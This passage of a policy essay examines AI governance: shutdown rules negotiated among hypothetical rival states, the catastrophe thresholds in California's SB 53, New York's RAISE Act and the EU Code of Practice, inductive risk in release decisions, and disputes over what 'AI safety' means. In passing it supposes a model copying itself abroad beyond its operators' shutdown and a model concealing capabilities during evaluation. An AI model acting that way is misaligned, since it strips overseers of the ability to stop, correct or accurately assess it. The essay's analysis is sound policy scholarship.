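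This list doesn't transfer well to rival states. A government that shapes its citizens' opinions through opaque technology is unlikely to sign a treaty against doing so, and two hostile governments will each regard some of the other's news as disinformation. Military AI is more promising. Stix and Maas point to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They kept to concrete policy goals, maintained links with Soviet colleagues, and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed without agreeing on a philosophy. The treaty lasted thirty years, but it still fits Rawls's description of a truce. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and American leaders wanted missile defences against other countries.

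Researchers also have a shared aim and legal institutions that rival states lack. Stix and Maas assume that both camps want responsible AI policy, while a government may want AI partly to weaken its rival. If the two camps persuade a legislature to pass a law, courts will interpret it and the police will enforce it. States that make an agreement must find their own ways to check compliance, interpret the text and respond to breaches. They also need a reason to stay in the agreement when one of them could gain by leaving, and wording that means the same thing in each language.

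How hard it is for states to agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons depends partly on why they fail to cooperate now. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) were fairly optimistic about cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they think mistrust and misunderstanding are often a bigger barrier than real differences in ethical principle. If they are right, inspections and contact between scientists may help more than a shared ethical vocabulary.

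Fung and Etienne (2021) are more doubtful about how much governments agree. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, they compare the principles of a Chinese government committee with those of a European expert group, and reject the view that the many published lists of AI principles are converging on a common core. They argue that ethics "by nature, is not consensual". This is a good reason to distrust matching lists of principles, but a weaker objection to an agreement on particulars, because parties can make one without claiming to share an ethics.

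### A shutdown rule with three supporters

Three imaginary governments, Arden, Borland and Corvia, each have a different reason to support a rule that nobody may run an AI system its operators cannot shut down. Arden wants to protect lives, and fears a system that causes a disaster its engineers cannot stop. Borland is a one-party state whose leaders want to stay in power, and a system that nobody can stop might escape the party's control. Corvia's government believes that being controlled by a machine violates human dignity, even if the machine treats people well.

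Arden, Borland and Corvia all sign a rule that companies must be able to shut down every copy of their AI systems. An inspector can test a system by ordering a shutdown and checking whether every copy stops within, say, ten minutes, without asking what the rule is for. Suppose a company's model copies itself to servers abroad and the company can't delete the copies. All three conclude that the company has broken the rule, though Arden sees a danger to life, Borland a threat to the party and Corvia an affront to dignity.

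Parties can agree on a rule more easily when it leaves out the reasons. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that long, abstract arguments that depend on several hypotheticals, such as those common in parts of the AI alignment community, will only ever appeal to some people. The paper also notes that it is hard to persuade people to spend resources on someone else's belief system. Under the shutdown rule, Borland can pay for inspections without accepting Corvia's theology or Arden's estimates of the risk.

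Now suppose a group of Borland's dissidents runs an AI system that translates banned news and helps workers organise strikes. The group can switch the system off at any time, but refuses when Borland orders it to.

By the ordinary meaning of the words, the dissidents have kept the rule. It requires operators to be able to shut their system down, which they can, but it doesn't require them to do so on anyone's orders. Borland replies that "operators" must include the lawful authorities, because it signed the treaty to prevent systems that the state can't stop. Corvia answers that silencing the dissidents would itself violate human dignity. Arden sees no threat to life and would rather not get involved. The three governments agree on every fact about the system, including that the switch works.

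The dissidents, expecting arrests, then divide the shutdown key among seven members in different countries, so that any five of them can switch the system off. Police in Borland arrest three, who refuse to use their parts of the key or hand them over. Only four are left, so the operators can no longer shut the system down. All three governments agree that the system breaks the rule, but they disagree about the remedy. Arden wants the system stopped by any means. Borland wants other countries to hand over the remaining four. Corvia wants the three prisoners released, which would give the group enough parts of the key again.

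Meanwhile, Borland's surveillance system, which its police can switch off in seconds, fully complies with the rule. Corvia signed to protect human dignity, but finds that the rule permits the surveillance system and is being used against the dissidents.

Rawls's test also separates the three governments, whose agreement is partly a consensus and partly a truce. Corvia supports the rule for moral reasons that don't depend on how powerful it is. Arden's reasons are also moral, but it would drop the rule if it became convinced that an unstoppable medical system would save more lives. Rawls has a similar doubt about utilitarians, who might restrict some people's basic liberties if doing so raised total welfare. Borland has an interest in being able to switch off its own machines, whether it is weak or strong. But if it feared a surprise attack, it might want a weapon that would keep fighting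 after its commanders were dead and that no enemy could capture and switch off.

### Who decides the hard cases

Critics can say that the three governments have only moved their disagreement from the rule to the word "operators". Some evidence suggests that this happens with AI ethics in practice. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that participants with experience of AI blamed a lack of values less than how institutions turn values into system rules and policies. They described institutions that write one narrow interpretation of a value into their rules and override local law and custom. These accounts concern governance frameworks, not treaties, but Borland could write a similarly narrow interpretation of "operators" into its own rules.

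Stix and Maas see the same danger in their own proposal. A carelessly written agreement might contain a rule like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which everyone can accept because it is too vague to apply. They call this a worst-of-both-worlds outcome, because it produces no policy and also discourages people from discussing their disagreement. They also warn that such agreements can be brittle, since parties who never examined their differences don't know which future question will expose them. The question of how to treat the dissidents' system could expose such differences.

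The shutdown rule is more useful than a slogan because it has clear cases, but their value depends on whether they include the dangerous systems. A model that copies itself around the world is an obvious breach and a plausible route to catastrophe. The dissidents' news service is a hard case, but it isn't going to kill everyone. An agreement that works for the self-copying model but fails for the news service would still achieve most of what Arden wanted. This seems to be the best argument for the approach. It is less convincing for military systems, where the stakes are high and governments have strong motives to argue about wording. Borland could say that its retaliation weapon does have a switch, and that only an enemy attack would leave nobody alive to use it.

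The parties can agree on a procedure for hard cases. *A theory of appropriateness* describes society as people who may disagree fundamentally but whose norms and institutions for resolving conflict hold them together. Rawls goes further and calls an agreement on justice "worthless" without agreed guidelines for inquiry and rules for assessing evidence. He would limit these to common sense and uncontroversial science, because elaborate calculations make people with conflicting interests suspicious of each other's arguments. By that standard, a timed shutdown test is much better than an estimate of how much of the future's expected value a system puts at risk.

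The three governments could therefore define "operators", publish the test, and send disputes to a panel with one member from each country. But the panel would still have to decide who ought to have the switch, because timing a shutdown doesn't show that. If Arden abstained in the dissidents' case, Borland and Corvia would split the vote one to one and the panel would decide nothing. If Arden voted with Corvia, Borland would lose two to one, so it would insist on a veto before signing. Borland can also ignore the panel or leave the treaty, whereas people who lose in a domestic court usually have to obey.

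A second complaint about vague agreements is that they let the powerful decide what the terms mean. If the treaty doesn't define "operators", each government will interpret it where it controls the police and the servers. Borland's reading will prevail in Borland, and a larger country could use its markets or its army to impose its reading on smaller ones. The people most affected may have had no say, as with the dissidents, who didn't negotiate the rule. By staying silent about their reasons, the governments show each other respect, as Sunstein says of judges, but the silence also lets Arden and Corvia avoid asking what Borland intends to do with the rule.

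*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants should handle disagreement between people, draws on Rawls, Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams for the principle that real conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation. A state can do this when it signs a treaty by attaching a declaration of how it understands a disputed term. If Borland declared that "operators" includes the state, Corvia could object, refuse to sign, or sign knowing how Borland read the term. The two states would not have to agree on the rule's purpose, but an honest declaration might end the negotiations.

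Rawls also explains how a truce can turn into something better. Religious toleration began in Europe as a reluctant alternative to endless civil war. He argues that people come to trust others whom they see deliberately keeping to fair terms, and that this trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed. Most people don't hold their doctrines as complete systems, so they may adjust a doctrine if they later notice that it conflicts with an arrangement that works. The three governments could begin by demonstrating shutdowns of their own civilian systems to one another, then move on to more sensitive systems if those demonstrations went well.

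But Rawls's process takes generations and depends on institutions that protect everyone's basic rights. Borland's dissidents have no such protection. Repeated demonstrations could convince Arden that Borland's machines stop when its officials press the button, without making Arden any more confident about whom Borland will arrest. AI may also change faster than trust between governments can grow. Stix and Maas regard incompletely theorized agreements as stopgaps. They admit that recommending one assumes the problem is urgent and the underlying dispute intractable, which others may deny.

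The governments could avoid the dissidents' case by limiting the rule to systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The treaty would then exclude a news service running on a few volunteers' computers, and Borland would have to pursue it under its own laws. The treaty would also exclude any small model that learned to copy itself, so Arden would want to know how small a dangerous model can be before it accepted a threshold.

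## Laws and company policies that define catastrophe by numbers

Legislators have already written numerical thresholds, both for the size of the AI systems that a law covers and for the harm they want to prevent. Some of them define a catastrophe by casualties and dollars of damage rather than by judging whether an event is terrible enough. This is the most practical attempt at neutrality so far, because people with different religions or theories of population ethics will still count the same number of deaths.

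### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

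- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

These figures contain several value judgments. An AI that steals $1.1 billion without hurting anyone meets the definition, but one that kills exactly 50 people does not. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, and there is no higher category, so 51 serious injuries are classed the same as the death of all humanity. Measuring damage in dollars gives more weight to the property of the rich. Destroying 2,000 houses worth $600,000 each does $1.2 billion in damage, which is over the threshold, but destroying 2,000 houses worth $20,000 each does only $40 million. A fall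 in share prices never counts, because a separate clause excludes lost equity value.

Legislators changed both the number of casualties required and how they were to be counted while considering the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that required more than 100 casualties but also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". A California State Assembly committee analysis also gives the figure of 100, while a later one, from September 2025, gives 50 people and a single incident. Suppose an AI system attacks a different hospital every week for twelve weeks, killing ten patients each time. The draft would have counted all 120 deaths together. Under the final law, a company's lawyers can argue that there were twelve incidents, none of them catastrophic. However, a single attack that killed 70 people would be catastrophic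 under the final law but not under the draft.

The single-incident rule leaves out most slow harm. If a medical chatbot gives 500 patients the wrong dose over a year, each case is a separate mistake, and bad advice is not on the list of three. The definition also leaves out loss of liberty. The imaginary council of twelve that rules ten million people through an obedient AI would not meet it, because the AI does not evade anyone's control and need not injure anyone. The law also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so whether the same deaths count can depend on who ordered the operation.

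New York has adopted the same definition. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used "critical harm", which required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage (TechRepublic, *RAISE Act*). The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and the new text matches California's definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

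New York's threshold therefore dropped from 100 people to 51 in a few months. The most likely reason is that companies wanted one definition rather than two. That is a sensible reason to change a law, but it is unrelated to how bad 51 deaths are.

### Laws without a body count

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without giving figures for deaths or damage. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Someone has to judge what is significant, and a newspaper's lawyer and an AI company's lawyer may well disagree.

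The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that AI companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying which humans. Signatories must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including concentration of power and risks to freedom of expression, privacy, democratic processes and "non-human welfare". The Code does not require a single incident, so slow harm and loss of liberty can both count. The European approach therefore includes much of what California's leaves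 out, but it is harder to apply.

The US Congress also avoided numbers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids as well as new technology. In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, existential risk means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, with no mention of lost potential or value. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The phrase "set back" implies that civilization is progressing toward something, an assumption critics also found in definitions based on humanity's potential. The Act also defines a smaller "catastrophic incident", which can involve severe effects on the economy or on "national morale".

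An earlier version, in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, referred to events that would "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. Dropping "destroy" probably changed nothing, since an event that destroys civilization also harms it. Congress could use loose wording because the Act mainly requires officials to assess these risks and report on them every ten years, and no fine depends on what counts as setting civilization back.

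| Law | Harm it counts | Single incident required? | Slow harm or lost liberty? | Whose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Mostly no | The developer's or user's |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Significant effects on the market, health, safety, security, rights or society | No | Yes | "Humans", not specified further |
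| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Human extinction, or significant harm to civilization | No, but it refers to "events or incidents" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A definition of catastrophe doesn't determine how large a chance of one is acceptable, and SB 53 sets no limit on that chance. It requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a cautious company some reason to write a vague framework with less in it to violate.

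The Code is stricter, since signatories may develop or release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable". It must divide most risks into measurable tiers, explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. The AI Office can see the company's reasoning, but the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster to check the company's conclusion against.

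The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the Code, including the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would be well above California's threshold but below OpenAI's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so what counts as acceptable risk could depend partly on what its rivals do.

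In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argue that companies should not decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Engineers cannot show that a system is safe enough until society has settled how much risk it will tolerate in return for the benefits. For nuclear power and other dangerous technologies in the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts settled this in public, even during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have instead set their own tolerances and used fear of China and of speculative existential risks to justify them. They warn that armed forces may therefore adopt AI systems that would fail the standards for other military equipment.

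They rely on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risks and let others decide which to accept. He thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when experts also made that decision.

Khlaaf and West are right that no public body has set a level of acceptable risk for advanced AI, and the laws in California and Europe do not set one. Their nuclear precedent supports their argument less clearly than they suggest, because Starr had worked on commercial nuclear power and the numerical limits they quote were his recommendations. A technologist's proposal can become a public standard if a legislature or regulator examines and adopts it. Blaming fear of extinction in general for lax standards is also odd, since many people who fear extinction want much stricter ones.

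### Inductive risk

Starr's division of labour assumes that experts can calculate a risk without making value judgments of their own. Philosophers of science have long doubted this. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

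AI companies face the same choice when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a company estimates a probability p that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Let L be the cost of releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, and B the cost of withholding one that turns out to be harmless. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

p × L < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + L).

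If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, a company should release its model only if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is below 1 percent. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5 percent. Two companies that each used one of these ratios and both put p at 2 percent would make opposite decisions, and running the test again would not settle their disagreement. The Code's safety margin must be "appropriate" and allow for errors in testing, but its size also depends on which mistake the company would rather make.

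The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the probability is 2 percent and let somebody else decide what to do, much as Starr wanted. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports 2 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 2 percent is the right figure.

Heather Douglas strengthened this answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on several occasions and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and calling it benign makes them more likely to permit a harmful one. The pathologists had to make these choices before anyone could calculate a probability.

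AI evaluators also face borderline cases. If a model completes six of the eight steps in a test of weapons knowledge, an evaluator has to decide whether that is a pass. If it fails all eight, the evaluator has to consider whether it lacked the ability or concealed it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by fixing their scoring rules in advance and publishing the doubtful cases, but they still have to choose the rules. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still useful, because a politician can disagree with the company's decision only if the company reports "2 percent" and not just "acceptable".

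### A deployment that saves more lives than it costs

Suppose everyone knew the exact probabilities. A company wants to deploy an AI system to design medicines. The system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people within the year, or 800,000 expected deaths. The medicines are expected to save one million lives.

If the only aim is to save as many people now alive as possible, the company should go ahead, because the expected gain is 200,000 lives. The average person also benefits, with a 1 in 8,000 chance that the medicines will save them and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system will kill them. But most people's chances differ from the average. A patient with an incurable cancer has much to gain, while a healthy child on an island that the medicines will never reach faces the risk without any benefit.

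Starr distinguished two ways of valuing risk that give different weight to how harm is spread. Individual risk is one person's annual chance of death, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit on individual risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The AI system's risk is at the upper limit and is 10,000 times the design target.

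A limit on individual risk also treats the AI system the same as a technology that is certain to kill 800,000 people a year, chosen at random worldwide, because each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 in both cases. Most people would probably see the two as very different, because humanity survives the second. A limit on societal risk can take this into account. The table applies six rules to the system, and the figures in the fifth rule are invented.

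| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people now alive | Expected gain of 200,000 lives | Accept |
| Save the most people, including 500 trillion who could live in future | Expected loss of about 50 billion lives | Reject |
| Keep each person's risk at or below 1 in 10,000 a year | Exactly at the limit | Accept, barely |
| Keep each person's risk at or below 1 in 100 million a year | 10,000 times too high | Reject |
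| Allow at most a 1 in a million chance of killing a million or more people | 100 times too high | Reject |
| Impose no risk of death on people without their consent | Billions have not consented | Reject |

The last rule is too strict as it stands, since it would ban cars, but many people share the intuition behind it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. This method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, although some may have had no alternative.

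Starr associated the first rule with autocracies. He thought their governments tend to treat the social cost of an accident as proportional to the expected harm, which makes the decision "rather automatic", as Khlaaf and West quote him. He thought democracies use a mixture of individual and societal standards. This contrast seems unfair to the many economists in democracies who add up expected lives, but the rule does leave out consent, how harm is distributed, and the difference between a large loss and a total one.

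The laws leave the decision largely to the company. In California, the company would have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material". If it decides so, it would have to assess the risk and publish a summary, but could then deploy the system unless its own framework prohibited that. For a signatory of the Code, deployment would depend on whether the system met the company's own criteria, so two signatories with different criteria could reach opposite decisions about the same system.

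In practice, nobody would know the probabilities exactly, and this matters even for the simplest rule. If the chance of killing everyone is 1 in 8,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, expected deaths rise to one million and the whole benefit disappears. No existing test could distinguish these two probabilities. A company that uses the first rule must still decide how sure it needs to be, so it also faces Rudner's problem.

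### The case for fixed numbers

Defenders of numerical definitions can accept all this. Like a speed limit, the number 50 reflects a value judgment, but it does well on sense (d), application, because people argue about their values when they choose the number and can then apply it without reopening the argument. A number also protects the rule from convenient reinterpretation. With a threshold of 50 deaths, a company that wants to release a profitable model can't dismiss 60 deaths by deciding that they are not "significant".

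A low threshold can also win support from people with different values. Total utilitarians and people with person-affecting views disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors, but both groups can support a threshold of 50 deaths because either event would far exceed it. Governments that include political content in their lists of AI risks could support it too, without shortening those lists. These groups would still disagree about how much to spend on each danger, because a single threshold doesn't rank the disasters above it.

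The two American laws are modest evidence that bargaining over numbers works. Legislators in California and New York began with different wording and ended up with the same definition, without having to settle what makes a disaster catastrophic. But the two states share a language, a federal government and most of the companies they regulate, so agreement was much easier for them than it would be for the United States and China.

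A more serious difficulty is that inspectors can only count deaths afterwards, while a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to identify them in advance. At that stage, the figure of 50 deaths is part of a forecast, and applying the law depends mostly on what counts as a "foreseeable and material risk", where neither "foreseeable" nor "material" has a numerical threshold. Even after a disaster, the death count may not settle whether the law applies. If 60 people die from an engineered virus and an AI model helped with one step of the recipe, people can agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about whether the model "materially" contributed.

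Fixed numbers work better for things that people can measure beforehand, such as computing power. A company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. SB 53 directs a state agency to review each year which models and developers the law should cover, and to favour criteria that are simple, that companies can apply early and that outsiders can verify. The agency does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

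However, measurable proxies go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. When the Code came out, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. Deciding when and how much to change the threshold means asking again which risks are worth regulating.

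A fixed number also settles the dispute in favour of those who were present when the parties chose it. The patients who received the wrong dose one at a time, and the ten million people under the council, would have to persuade the parties to change a definition that appeals mainly because it is fixed.

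## Political commitments in Western definitions of AI safety

American legislators chose the figures in SB 53, and researchers working mostly in the United States and Britain gave "AI safety" its usual meaning. A Chinese negotiator who suspects that Western definitions are political could start by asking who those researchers were and what they cared about. Several Western scholars have already asked this, and many conclude that the term favors one side. They disagree about which side it favors and whether a better definition would be broader or narrower.

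### The community behind the term

For about a decade, according to Albergotti, "AI safety" was a term used by a small group of people who worried about largely theoretical catastrophes. Researchers who studied algorithmic bias and surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the group as an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. In their account, web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind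 these decisions also increasingly shapes how companies, academics, the media and policymakers think about AI.

Money helped, and Ahmed and colleagues point to Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which made grants to many such projects in 2022 before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, add that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

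This history explains much of why extinction came first on the agenda. It is poor evidence that the agenda is wrong, since a foundation can fund research that reaches true findings, and rival fields also have funders and shared convictions. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary* that AI ethics researchers have moral commitments too. They tend to prioritise the worst-off, while safety researchers tend to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations.

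The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies descend from the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, particularly in their ideas about intelligence, and that they combine a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse. On their account, fear of the apocalypse has given believers a reason to build superintelligent AI before anyone else does.

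Critics of the acronym, as Bristow and colleagues report, reply that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. That reply seems right about extinction. If an AI system is likely to kill everyone, a warning about it is worth heeding even if it comes from a eugenicist. The reply works less well when a definition contains the advocates' values. Bostrom counts a permanent technological plateau as an existential risk, which makes sense mainly to someone who already wants what further technology would bring. Gebru and Torres therefore give readers a reason to look for transhumanist values in a definition, but their argument does not by itself show that a particular definition contains them.

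### How much the word covers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini compare two definitions of the field. On the "Catastrophic Conception", AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. On the "Safety Conception", which they favour, it includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is an engineered plague or a biased hiring program. They find that people often profess the broad definition but follow the narrow one in practice. Wikipedia's article defines AI safety broadly, as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

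They ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, not what the phrase really means. They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. A language model gives out bomb-making instructions and produces hate speech for the same reason, the content of its training text, so a definition that separates the two hides a connection. They also think funders should compare projects by how much harm each would prevent. Work on catastrophes would then lose its automatic priority, and they suspect that other work would prevent more harm.

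That comparison requires a judgment about how bad one harm is relative to another. Suppose one project would stop a bank's software from wrongly refusing 20,000 mortgages, and another would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The Safety Conception counts both as safety research, but it doesn't determine how many refused mortgages are as bad as a death. It also leaves open what counts as a harm. Borland, the imaginary one-party state, could call a chatbot harmful for explaining how to organise a strike and say its censors do safety research. The broad definition fits the American civil rights tradition well, but it would also suit a government that wanted its own political worries treated as safety problems.

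How narrow AI safety research appears depends on how the field is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found varied work on present-day systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, but their search terms included "robust", which brings in such papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, put ordinary robustness research in a separate category. They had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, as they define it, grew from 0.5 percent of papers to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts.

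Catastrophe hardly appears in the papers either, which is awkward for both camps. Of 2,182 safety papers, 28 are mainly about controlling AI systems, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most of the others are about how models work internally, how to break them, or how to train them to behave. Some of that research may be meant to prevent catastrophes even though the abstracts don't mention them, and the field publishes much of its work on forums and as preprints. Still, the claim that AI safety is only about the end of the world describes the field's public statements better than its conference papers.

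*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews papers that discuss the end of the world. A search of two academic databases returned 233 results, and removing duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject left 81. The review found that these papers often define AI by comparing it with people, leave "artificial general intelligence" vague, and calculate probabilities for events that have never happened. Almost none discusses who owns the data centres, who can get chips, or what the companies want. A rare exception compares runaway AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people better than any person could.

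Leaving out the owners has political consequences, because if AI seems to develop by itself, there seems to be no company to regulate. But Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and their method excluded all three. Their search would probably have missed Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups, which is almost entirely about who has access to the best systems. Their review is good evidence about a small part of the academic literature as of September 2024, but weaker evidence about the whole field. Finding that an author left out politics also doesn't show that the author's forecast is wrong.

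### Whose harm counts

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published a letter in *Science* titled *AI safety on whose terms?* Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, and companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical research could not answer the most important questions. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Albergotti quotes Nelson's view that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to "human rights, social justice, and democracy".

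The letter is right that an engineer cannot find out from a model what the model ought to protect. It doesn't offer a neutral replacement or claim to. A definition that lists democracy among the things to keep safe sides against Borland more openly than one that lists only survival.

Silva and Oduro object to the word "catastrophe" itself. They follow Ahmed and colleagues in arguing that what is catastrophic depends on who defines it, and they develop the point using the work of the Caribbean philosopher Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as though he were all of humanity, and that it defined him by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom it ranked as less than human. By this reasoning, anti-Blackness has been a catastrophe for centuries, but a field that reserves the word for harms that would reach everyone classifies anti-Blackness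 as "bias".

They support this with a count of papers, in which eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. They admit that part of this result comes from their rules, which classify most research on social bias as ethics, and they offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, isn't really independent, because the rules determine which papers count as safety papers. The other two are better. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5 percent of all the papers. Only three of the 254 describe racial harm in the language of safety, even though some of them study safety measures. Several found that filters meant to remove toxic language worked against speakers of African American English.

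The line between "safety" and "ethics" follows the boundary between two research communities rather than the severity of the harm. This matters most for disasters short of extinction. Silva and Oduro mention a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for treatment. Any deaths from such a program would probably occur one at a time, so California's single-incident rule would exclude them. Extinction, by contrast, would kill Black people along with everybody else, so someone can accept all of Wynter's historical account and still want to prevent extinction. They can also suspect that a field with such blind spots will overlook some of the ways extinction might happen.

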